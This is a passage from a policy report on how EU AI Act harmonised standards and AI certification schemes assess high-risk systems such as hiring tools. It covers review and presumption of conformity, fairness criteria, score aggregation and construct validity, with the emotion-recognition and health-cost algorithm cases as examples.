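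The Commission then reviews the standard. For other laws it has often relied on outside consultants, but for the AI Act it plans to use its own staff, with help from its Joint Research Centre. The reviewers work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission, a standard should fit the legislation, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests that are appropriate for demonstrating compliance. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

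If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after this citation. It means that a system that follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Vendors may choose another method, but they then have to show that it is good enough. If a vendor follows the standard, the authorities would have to show that the system breaks the law anyway.

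The presumption makes the choice of criteria matter more than it does in a voluntary scheme. If a cited standard contained a poor test of bias, a vendor's system could pass it, reject good candidates and still count as compliant until an authority proved otherwise. The European Commission's request limits the presumption to those requirements in Articles 9 to 15, or parts of them, that the standard covers. The presumption does not protect vendors from discrimination law. The European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

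The review seems substantive. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the drafts then available and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with the standards' structure, scope and fit with one another. The Commission also rejected the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in what the standard and the Act mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

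The points the Commission highlights from its checklist mostly concern clarity, legal fit and repeatability. A test based on the ratio of selection rates could do well on all three and still miss the goal. Whether reviewers would catch this depends largely on how seriously they take the word "appropriate".

General standards have another limit that no reviewer can fix. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards prescribe methods and the form of the evidence, and that sector-specific standards add the thresholds. This is sensible, but none of the main standards that Portail Qualité lists is specific to recruitment. Unless someone writes one, a vendor of hiring software may learn from the standards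 how to look for bias but still have to decide for itself how much is acceptable.

### The vendor examines its own tool

For most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for hiring, education and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself by a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Many buyers will wrongly assume that these systems must pass an outside inspection.

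The European Union states in a recital to the 2026 law that biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that currently involve outside assessment bodies. Even providers of biometric systems can choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the procedure for the product, which may or may not involve an outside body.

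So the CE mark on a hiring tool will be a self-declaration, the type that Cihon and colleagues rated lowest for whether holders meet the criteria. The threat of later checks should deter false declarations, since authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The strength of this deterrent will depend on how often authorities check.

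Vendors can also argue that an Annex III system is exempt from the requirements because it poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as a tool that scores CVs almost certainly does.

It is also not obvious what the vendor's assessment covers when each employer sets up the tool differently. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, but has no auditable rule of its own for when two versions in use at the same time count as the same system. If a supermarket has the tool weigh experience heavily and a hospital switches that feature off, it is unclear whether test results from the first are evidence about the second. Ferrario would compare the versions' intended function, the commitments that come with it, such as accuracy and safeguards against bias,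 and how well each version meets those commitments. An assessor could do that only if vendors described the intended purpose much more precisely than "supports recruitment".

### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC are well behind schedule. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, they had published EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. They were still drafting standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment.

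The publication of EN 18286 does not mean that the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act. It is unclear whether it has cited EN 18286 since then, so vendors should check the journal before relying on the standard. Vendors of hiring software can now use EN 18286 to organise how they run their business, but they have no finished European standard written for the Act for testing their products for bias.

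The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to do so. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Instead, Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU's reasons included the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards are officially voluntary, but lawmakers evidently did not think companies could manage without them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they only give the EU more time.

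A less noticed provision may matter more to job candidates. A vendor that lawfully puts a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale with no conformity assessment. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most tools, but it gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

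### Is an acceptable risk enough?

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU has thereby conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. People may have good reasons to distrust a system even if experts judge its risks acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and was overstating what its law could do. They are unsure whether the Act will make citizens trust AI, and think people may trust systems too much or too little.

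They were writing about the Act as the Commission first proposed it, but the final version still relies on acceptable risk. The objection is especially strong for the hiring tool because the vendor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the employer gets the savings, while the candidates, who bear the risk, take no part in the decision.

In the Act's defence, a law needs requirements that an authority can enforce. An inspector can find a risk assessment inadequate, but can hardly order a company to be trustworthy. Trustworthiness can also be defined in a way that allows it to be checked. On Ferrario's account, an AI system is trustworthy if it keeps a set of commitments suited to its function and context, and how well it keeps them can vary over time. This is closer to the guidelines than a single verdict before launch. However, it doesn't settle who writes the commitments, and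 a vendor that writes its own will presumably choose ones it can keep.

My reading of Laux and colleagues' case would be unfair to the Act if it treated the word as the whole problem.

The duties behind the label, such as keeping logs and checking data for bias, can protect candidates whether or not anyone calls the tool trustworthy. The label does more harm when an employer takes it to mean that the tool is trustworthy in the sense the guidelines describe.

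### Who settles what fairness requires

The other dispute is about who writes the criteria. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), asks lawmakers to write laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little discretion in interpreting them.

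Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt take up the same problem in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). Standards bodies could answer the hard ethical questions themselves, which would be undemocratic, or write down only what everyone already agrees on, which would leave the hard questions to developers and create a false sense of safety. Laux et al. prefer standards that require minimum testing and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide can do so locally with the right information. For example, a vendor would have to publish its selection rates for women and men, and a works council or regulator could decide whether those rates were good enough. This approach suits goals on which people reasonably disagree, but it would be demanding for a small employer with no works council or statistician.

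Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, has focused on who sits in JTC 21. By its count, 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts use different categories, so an independent expert in one might be a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations. The Commission says that even the internal list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

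The Commission also argues that industry should help write the standards, since it has the technical knowledge and will have to use them. That is a fair reason to involve industry in designing a test, but a weaker reason to involve it in choosing the threshold, on which engineers have no special authority.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) disclaimed responsibility for the technical content of standards but noted the Commission's power to review them. The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice: *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in access to them. The campaigners wanted the Commission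 to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, as it does to some extent for its own expert groups.

The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting closely, with seven officials registered as observers, and reviews the substance of every standard before citing it. It said it cannot dictate technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. It rejected the rules for expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI. It also said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

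The European Ombudsman was not immediately satisfied. In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but not on whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval, and that the Commission was working to involve civil society more. She also made suggestions on transparency and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies open up their procedures.

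The decision counters the criticism that no public official checks the standards. It cannot show that the checks work, because most of the standards were unfinished during her inquiry. She also did not have to decide whether a test of bias measures unfairness to candidates, which is a scientific question rather than one of good administration.

A new law may end some of the secrecy. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standards, and *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusiveness requirements among the changes. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it may well come too late for the standards that JTC 21 is writing now.

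## What do existing certification schemes check?

Several organisations already sell certificates for AI systems or publish certification criteria, so companies that want a certificate do not have to wait for the EU's harmonised standards. The schemes cover similar topics, such as reliability, transparency and human oversight, but differ in what a vendor has to show.

An assessor of the hiring tool could ask for a document that explains how the vendor defines fairness, a procedure for investigating complaints, the result of a bias test, or an outcome, such as how many good candidates missed out on a job because of the tool. Outcomes are closest to the goal, and documents are usually furthest from it. Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* states the assumption behind checking procedures, which is that good processes lead to good AI applications.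 Many applications also cannot run without such processes, so even an assessor who doubts the assumption has a reason to check them.

### Fraunhofer: the vendor sets the target

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents the Fraunhofer catalogue, first published in German in 2021. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the vendor or assessor first rates how much harm a failure could do. A dimension with a low rating needs no further work. Reliability can never be rated low, because if a system's mistakes did not matter, it could just as well give random answers.

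For every remaining dimension, the vendor analyses the risks, sets criteria, describes what it did to meet them and argues that this was enough. A label on each item shows whether it requires a document, a test, a process or a combination.

The first fairness criterion is labelled as a documentation requirement. The vendor must define the groups its system might disadvantage, choose at least one fairness metric, set a "target interval" of acceptable values and justify these choices. Later items require testing against the target and monitoring once the system is in use.

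The catalogue lists 19 definitions of fairness but no thresholds, because it is meant for every kind of AI. Bisconti and Galisai see the same difficulty in general standards. The catalogue leaves the vendor a lot of freedom. With the same limit, the hiring tool could pass or fail depending on whether its vendor chose to compare all candidates or only suitable ones. An assessor can reject a weak justification, so the result depends heavily on how well the assessor understands hiring.

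A system can also get a positive result before anyone uses it. Assessors using the catalogue mainly check whether the processes planned for operation would be sufficient if the company carried them out. Poretschkin and colleagues say that an assessment during operation should check that these processes exist and work. A buyer should therefore ask when the assessment took place.

### VDE: grades for having a metric

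The German engineering association VDE modelled its scheme on the energy labels of household appliances, according to VDE (2022). A product gets a grade from A to G for each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, the document also known as VDE SPEC 90012, explain how to reach the grades. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Each value has a few criteria, each criterion has several indicators, which are mostly questions, and the observables are the possible answers, with a grade for each. (A VDE "criterion" is therefore a group of questions, not a single condition for passing.)

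Indicator F1.5 checks whether the company has metrics to track fairness. One metric earns a poor grade and several earn a better one. For an A, the metrics must fit the company's definition of fairness throughout the system's life, and the company must have developed them with affected and marginalised groups and documented them publicly.

These are good practices, and most schemes do not ask vendors to involve affected groups. Publishing the metrics also informs the public, but the grade does not depend on what they show. A vendor could get an A on this indicator by publishing detailed results showing that its tool rejects suitable women far more often than suitable men.

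The only percentages in the fairness section concern electricity. A company whose data centres run on less than 20% renewable energy gets a G on that indicator, and one with at least 99% gets a B, or an A if the centres are also "climate positive". Electricity probably has percentage thresholds because it is easy to measure.

### ZHAW and AI Verify: tests without a pass mark

Denzel, Brunner and colleagues argue in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* that existing schemes describe processes in detail but are vague about technical methods. They apply this criticism to Fraunhofer's catalogue, the programme of the French metrology laboratory LNE, and CertifAIEd, a programme from the engineers' association IEEE that covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Their own scheme, from the Swiss university ZHAW and the certification company CertX, draws on 38 standards and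 guidance documents. It pairs each objective with "means of compliance" and links these to methods for testing a model.

One objective is to test the model under the conditions likely in use and document the results. Denzel and colleagues tried this on a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They added camera noise, changed the brightness, and ran 1,000 simulations for each test image at each level of disturbance. Average accuracy fell from 71.3% with mild noise to 67.5% with the stronger noise and brightness changes combined, and the uncertainty around that average grew from ±13 to ±35 percentage points. The program's confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right.

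This is much better evidence than a written claim that the model is robust. It is still not enough to decide whether the program should pass, because the scheme leaves the applicant to set the performance goals and the example has none. Another objective in the same example is to define the stakeholders and document the choice. The answer given, "Physicians, developer", leaves out the patients.

*AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes a later version with 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Of the objectives, 62 concern human oversight and two concern safety. That version did not yet cover fairness or data privacy, so it would have been a poor choice for assessing a hiring tool.

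AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about a company's processes. One of its fairness tests compares how often a system wrongly rejects members of different groups. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, the test would return 50% for women and 30% for men. AI Verify sets no ethical standard, so readers of its report have to decide whether that difference is tolerable. The results are therefore more useful to a regulator with statisticians than to an employer who wants a quick answer.

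### Certificates for organisations, and a new Austrian offer

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to keep records of using it. The vendor of the hiring tool could carry out the assessment, find that older candidates do badly, record the finding and keep its certificate while it considers what to do. An organisation can also leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it gives reasons.

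The Austrian scheme TRUSTED AI comes from the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre in Hagenberg and the university in Linz, which now offer it through a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI. According to its press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), assessors look at performance figures, robustness, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. They mainly ask whether a system can demonstrate the quality needed for a defined area of application. This suits a hiring tool that every employer configures differently, because the vendor must say which set-up the certificate covers.

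The press release gives no criterion or threshold, though, so it advertises the test without showing that it is strict. It also says that experts from TRUSTIFAI's circle help write the standards for the AI Act, and presents this as an advantage. These experts will know the standards well, but they also have an interest in standards that create demand for assessments.

| Scheme | One of its criteria | What it asks for |
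|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Choose a fairness metric and a target, and justify both | Document |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Have metrics in place to track fairness | Procedure |
| ZHAW scheme | Test the model on disturbed inputs | Test result |
| AI Verify | Compare how often the system wrongly rejects members of different groups | Test result |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Have a process for assessing effects on people and society | Procedure |

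None of these five criteria requires measuring an outcome. Fraunhofer's item on monitoring a system in operation comes closest, but it covers only the system's outputs. The hiring tool's outputs are scores, and a recruiter may treat two candidates with the same score differently.

### What became of Malta's programme

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) announced "the world's first national AI certification programme". Nobody had applied by the time Cihon and colleagues studied it. After a review, the authority opened a consultation on a new risk-based assurance framework, according to the OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025). It is unclear how many AI systems, if any, the authority later certified.

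The Malta Digital Innovation Authority has done better than its certification programme. Its *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025* says the authority originally focused on certifying technology and now has a broader, more strategic role. It leads Malta's implementation of the AI Act and still lists voluntary certification among its regulations. Being first evidently did not create demand for certification. Malta asked developers to pay for special logging and control software when no law required a certificate and few buyers knew what one meant.

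### How schemes combine scores

A certification scheme usually has to combine many results into one verdict. Suppose a scheme scores six dimensions from 0 to 10, and the hiring tool gets 3 for fairness and 9 for everything else. Its average is 8, so it passes if the scheme requires an average of at least 7, but fails if the scheme requires at least 7 in every dimension.

Even if fairness counts double, the average is about 7.3 and the tool passes. Counting it triple lowers the average to 6.75, below the 7 needed to pass. Averaging lets good cybersecurity compensate for unfairness, but good cybersecurity doesn't help a candidate whom the tool wrongly rejected.

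When a scheme requires a minimum in every dimension, each extra test is another chance for a good system to fail through bad luck. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only about a 74% chance of passing all six. A scheme with strict minimums therefore needs reliable tests.

VDE mostly uses averages. An A counts as 0 points and a G as 6. The assessor averages the indicators to grade each criterion, then averages the criteria to grade the value, rounding both times. Some indicators can override the average. A G on a "negative anchor" gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A. If a system has several parts, such as two datasets with different documentation, the worse one counts.

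The fairness grade averages three criteria with equal weight: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool never defined or measured fairness and never checked its data for bias, but gets top grades for its suppliers and its data centres. Its points are 6, 0 and 0, which average 2, so the tool gets a C for fairness. An employer who saw that C would probably think the tool was reasonably fair to candidates.

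To VDE's credit, its scheme grades each of the five values separately, with no overall grade, so a good grade for privacy cannot hide a bad one for fairness.

Fraunhofer's catalogue has the assessor judge whether the remaining risk in each dimension is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, rather than award points. The system fails if the risk is unacceptable in any dimension rated medium or high for potential harm. It passes if all the remaining risks are negligible. Otherwise, it can pass only if the vendor plausibly shows that the remaining risks are unavoidable because reducing them would cause problems elsewhere. For example, explaining a system in more detail can help attackers.

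This seems the best of the rules described here, since it protects each dimension without demanding the impossible. Its weakness is the middle category, because a vendor with good writers can present many shortcomings as unavoidable trade-offs, and two assessors may well disagree about whether to believe the vendor.

### Who chooses the weights and thresholds?

Hauschke and Hildebrandt justify VDE's equal weights by saying that the criteria "all have the same significance". They offer no argument that a vendor's electricity matters as much to fairness as its testing for bias. The scheme leaves companies, users or governments to set a minimum grade.

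The group behind it included experts from Bosch, BASF, Siemens, SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd and several universities. It listed no trade union or consumer organisation, and VDE's rules do not require all interested parties to take part. The group's membership matters because, as the document acknowledges, choosing indicators involves value judgments at every level.

IEEE, VDE and the French initiative Positive AI have since combined their work. Their joint specification grades products on six principles instead of passing or failing them, according to Casadomo (2024). The six match the requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines but leave out accountability, which VDE's own scheme had included.

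Choosing a scheme's dimensions also means choosing weights, because any dimension left out has a weight of zero. The *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026), for a voluntary seal from the Austrian research company Know Center, lists "economic viability" and "digital sovereignty" among its principles, alongside fairness and data protection. A buyer may care about the first two, but a hiring tool can satisfy both and still treat candidates badly.

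Under Fraunhofer's catalogue and the ZHAW scheme, the applicant proposes the thresholds and the assessor reviews the reasons for them. The applicant knows the product best, but it also knows its own test results and can choose a threshold just below them. Schemes could make this harder by requiring applicants to fix thresholds before testing. They could also require a comparison with something outside the product, such as how often human recruiters pass over suitable candidates in the same set of applications.

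### A test case: recognising emotions in faces

Autischer and colleagues used the Fraunhofer catalogue to examine the reliability and fairness of an emotion-recognition program. They rebuilt the program, which was no longer maintained. It came from RIOT, an art installation in which visitors watch a film while a webcam records their faces. The software classifies each expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes accordingly.

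The documented accuracy of the first version was about 54%, which is mediocre but well above the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. Testing showed that the program's confidence in its answers, which the documents had not revealed, was only about 27%, barely more than an equal split among the four. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a program divides its confidence, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options.

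Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added a third collection of photographs and labelled the faces by gender, race and age group. To prepare the model for real conditions, they altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting, blur, hair across the face and head coverings. They also halved the number of calm faces so that these would not dominate the training.

| | First version | Improved version |
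|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | No data | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | No data | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | No data | 45.61% |

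The improved version passed because its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum and the team judged the differences between groups acceptable. The catalogue helped by making the team look for problems that a single accuracy figure had hidden, and they fixed several of them.

The team measured the two versions on different photographs, which weakens the evidence of improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the new images being easier. Higher confidence is also not always better, because a program's average confidence should match its accuracy. The new version was 78.7% confident on average but right about 68% of the time. If the confidence figure covers all its answers, the program went from very underconfident to somewhat overconfident.

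The fairness verdict is even more debatable. Accuracy for people aged 70 or over was more than 20 points lower than for every younger age group, and well below the 60% minimum for the system as a whole. Autischer and colleagues could not find more photographs of older people, and noted that older people are not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be closed before the system could be certified for other uses. The verdict is defensible for an art installation, but it depends heavily on the people who set the limits. The study gives no numerical limit for differences between groups and does not explain why the minimum accuracy was 60%.

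### What the criteria left unasked

All these figures measure how often the program agrees with the labels on the photographs. The labels mostly record which emotion other people saw in a face or which expression someone posed, not what the person felt. A program could therefore agree with every label, for every group, and still be wrong about people's emotions.

Recital 44 of the AI Act cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within a single person. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A system could pass the fairness and reliability criteria and still lack a sound scientific basis.

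Fraunhofer's catalogue gives an assessor a chance to ask whether a system measures what it is meant to. One reliability criterion covers the truthfulness of the data and the correctness of its labels, and another requires the vendor to justify its metrics. But the catalogue's example of how to ensure correct labels is to have two people check them, or to use special software. Two people can agree on a wrong label, such as "angry" for the face of someone who is only concentrating.

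How much this matters depends on what the output is supposed to mean. The installation needs only a film that reacts to faces, so "this face looks angry" is good enough. The same output would be much harder to defend if an employer took it to mean that a candidate has a bad temper.

The hiring tool can have the same problem even if it uses no camera. If its vendor trained it on recruiters' past decisions, an accuracy of 90% means that it agrees with those decisions 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Its score for a CV may be labelled "suitability", but none of the criteria in the table above requires anyone to check whether candidates with high scores do the job better.

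## How can one tell whether a criterion measures its goal?

A vendor that calls its tool's score "suitability" is making a claim about candidates that nobody can check by looking at the score. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s with tests of anxiety, intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to collect evidence when there is no perfect standard to compare a test with. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct, the quality the test is meant to measure.

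Certifiers can borrow the method, but psychologists often use "criterion" to mean the result they compare a test with, such as later performance at work. In this report, a criterion is still a condition for passing, and that result is called an "outcome measure".

### Validating a claim

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, that figure is all they need to report. But if they say the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, they have to rule out other explanations. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat more because they care more about exams.

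Further evidence can separate the two explanations. In the example, scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, though they probably would if the questionnaire measured ambition. Each result tests one link in what Cronbach and Meehl call a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. When a prediction fails, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. Researchers can choose which of these to pursue, but anyone who wants to use the test on people has the burden of showing that it measures what it is meant to.

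"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) states that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, a hiring score could be good evidence of how long someone will stay in a job but no evidence of how hard they will work.

Validity is also a matter of degree, and one number rarely expresses it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is not part of creativity as the tester defines it. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with solving a puzzle that requires some creativity, the square of 0.60 gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the relevant share. That share is then between 36% and 84%, and only more studies can narrow the range.

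Samuel Messick later extended this idea by arguing that the consequences of using a test are part of its validity. Michael Kane extended it by treating validation as checking an argument. In his approach, a tester writes down every step from the observation to the decision, then tests the steps, starting with the most doubtful. For the hiring tool, the steps go from a CV to a score, from the score to a prediction of how well the applicant would do the job, and from that prediction to a recruiter's decision not to open the application. A vendor may have excellent evidence for the first step and none for the others.

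The steps described earlier, from a background concept to a score, come from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. They wanted to separate disputes about which definition to choose from disputes about whether the scores fit the chosen one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of mathematical ability. Software engineers may want to know whether a model calculates accurately in their application, while cognitive scientists may want to compare it with human thinking. One has to choose a definition before one can judge whether a maths test for AI is valid.

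### What a certifier would have to collect

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to software that makes or informs decisions about people. It distinguishes seven aspects of construct validity, five of which are the most useful to a certifier. The table applies these five to the criterion that a hiring tool must recommend women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men.

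| Kind of validity | What it means | Evidence a certifier would need for the 0.8 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The measure covers the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else | A written definition of fairness, with a list of what the ratio leaves out, such as age |
| Convergent | It agrees with validated measures of the same construct | Results for pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's gender |
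| Discriminant | It does not pick up other constructs | Ratios for the same tool on applicant pools with different mixes of experience |
| Predictive | It predicts relevant facts that did not go into it | A follow-up of whether suitable women lose fewer chances where the ratio is higher |
| Consequential | Acting on it has acceptable effects | Records of what vendors changed in order to pass, and which candidates gained or lost |

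Content validity is the easiest kind to examine, because it mostly takes reading and argument. A certifier can examine it before anyone runs a test, ideally with some job candidates taking part.

Convergent evidence is only as good as the measure used for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and counts a new arrest as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests. This agreement would not show that the scores measure reoffending well, since all the tools would miss crimes that never led to an arrest and count some arrests of innocent people.

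The 0.8 criterion looks weak on discriminant validity because the ratio partly measures who applied. For example, a tool might ignore gender and put forward everyone with at least five years' experience. If 60% of the men and 45% of the women who apply have that much, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. If a recruitment campaign attracts more experienced women and the women's figure rises to 54%, the ratio is 0.9 and the same tool passes. Some people would argue that rewarding experience is itself unfair to women who took time off to raise children, in which case the ratio measures something relevant. The certifier needs a definition of fairness to settle that.

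Predictive evidence takes the longest to collect. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it differs from the usual machine learning test, in which developers check a model on held-out data. Predictive validity requires an outside measure, such as how candidates later performed at work. Consequential evidence also becomes available only after people use the tool, so a certifier must return to collect it.

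### When spending stood in for illness

The best-known failure of a proxy in this field comes from American health care. Health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. One widely used tool predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients are the sickest. Cost data are also convenient because insurers already have them.

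In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested that assumption with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large health system. According to NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation, they had both the insurance claims that go into the risk scores and medical records that showed how ill the patients were. At each level of risk, the team compared the two groups' chronic conditions and biological measurements. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill.

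Among patients the tool rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The disparity arose because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on White patients who were just as ill. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports an average spending difference of $1,801 a year. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

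The tool predicted costs well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study of the same problem, points out that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients. A certifier who required equal accuracy for both groups, measured against actual spending, would have passed the tool.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they changed the tool to predict a combination of costs and health, measuring health by the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this change reduced bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* gives 84%, reporting that the number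 of chronic conditions among Black patients that the tool failed to account for fell from nearly 50,000 to about 8,000.

Jacobs and Wallach show that several kinds of validation would have exposed the problem. Checking content validity would have shown that costs reflect access to care as well as illness. Checking discriminant validity would have shown that the scores were related to race in the wrong direction, since Black Americans are on average in worse health and should have been more likely to qualify. Checking predictive validity would have shown that the same score corresponded to different levels of health in the two groups.

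*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues instead that the tool would have passed a conventional check of construct or predictive validity, because cost is a reliable and well-measured stand-in for the use of health care. That is true if the validator takes use as the construct. But the programmes were for people in need, and comparing scores with illness is an ordinary test of predictive validity. The paper's argument is stronger if it means that validators tend to compare a score with whatever data they have. Jacobs and Wallach applied their framework after Obermeyer's team had found the bias, so the case shows that validation could have caught it, but not that a validator would have thought to look.

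Checking the target would have required little data. The 2025 study used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to test a method for detecting bad targets. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and reports that samples of this size were enough to pick the least biased of the three.

Chronic conditions in medical records are also a proxy for illness. Someone who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses, so the records may understate how ill some Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by using biological measurements as well, but patients have to visit a clinic for those too.

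For a hiring tool, recruiters' past decisions are a similarly convenient target, and they also reflect whom recruiters were willing to consider.

### What noise does to the evidence

Measurement errors can be systematic or random. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using AI models as judges, links systematic errors to validity and random ones to reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements or different assessors give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate systematic error with dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate their height but men do so more. Averaging thousands of profiles would remove most random error but would not correct this exaggeration. Their example of poor reliability, taken from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, is a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and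 96 the next.

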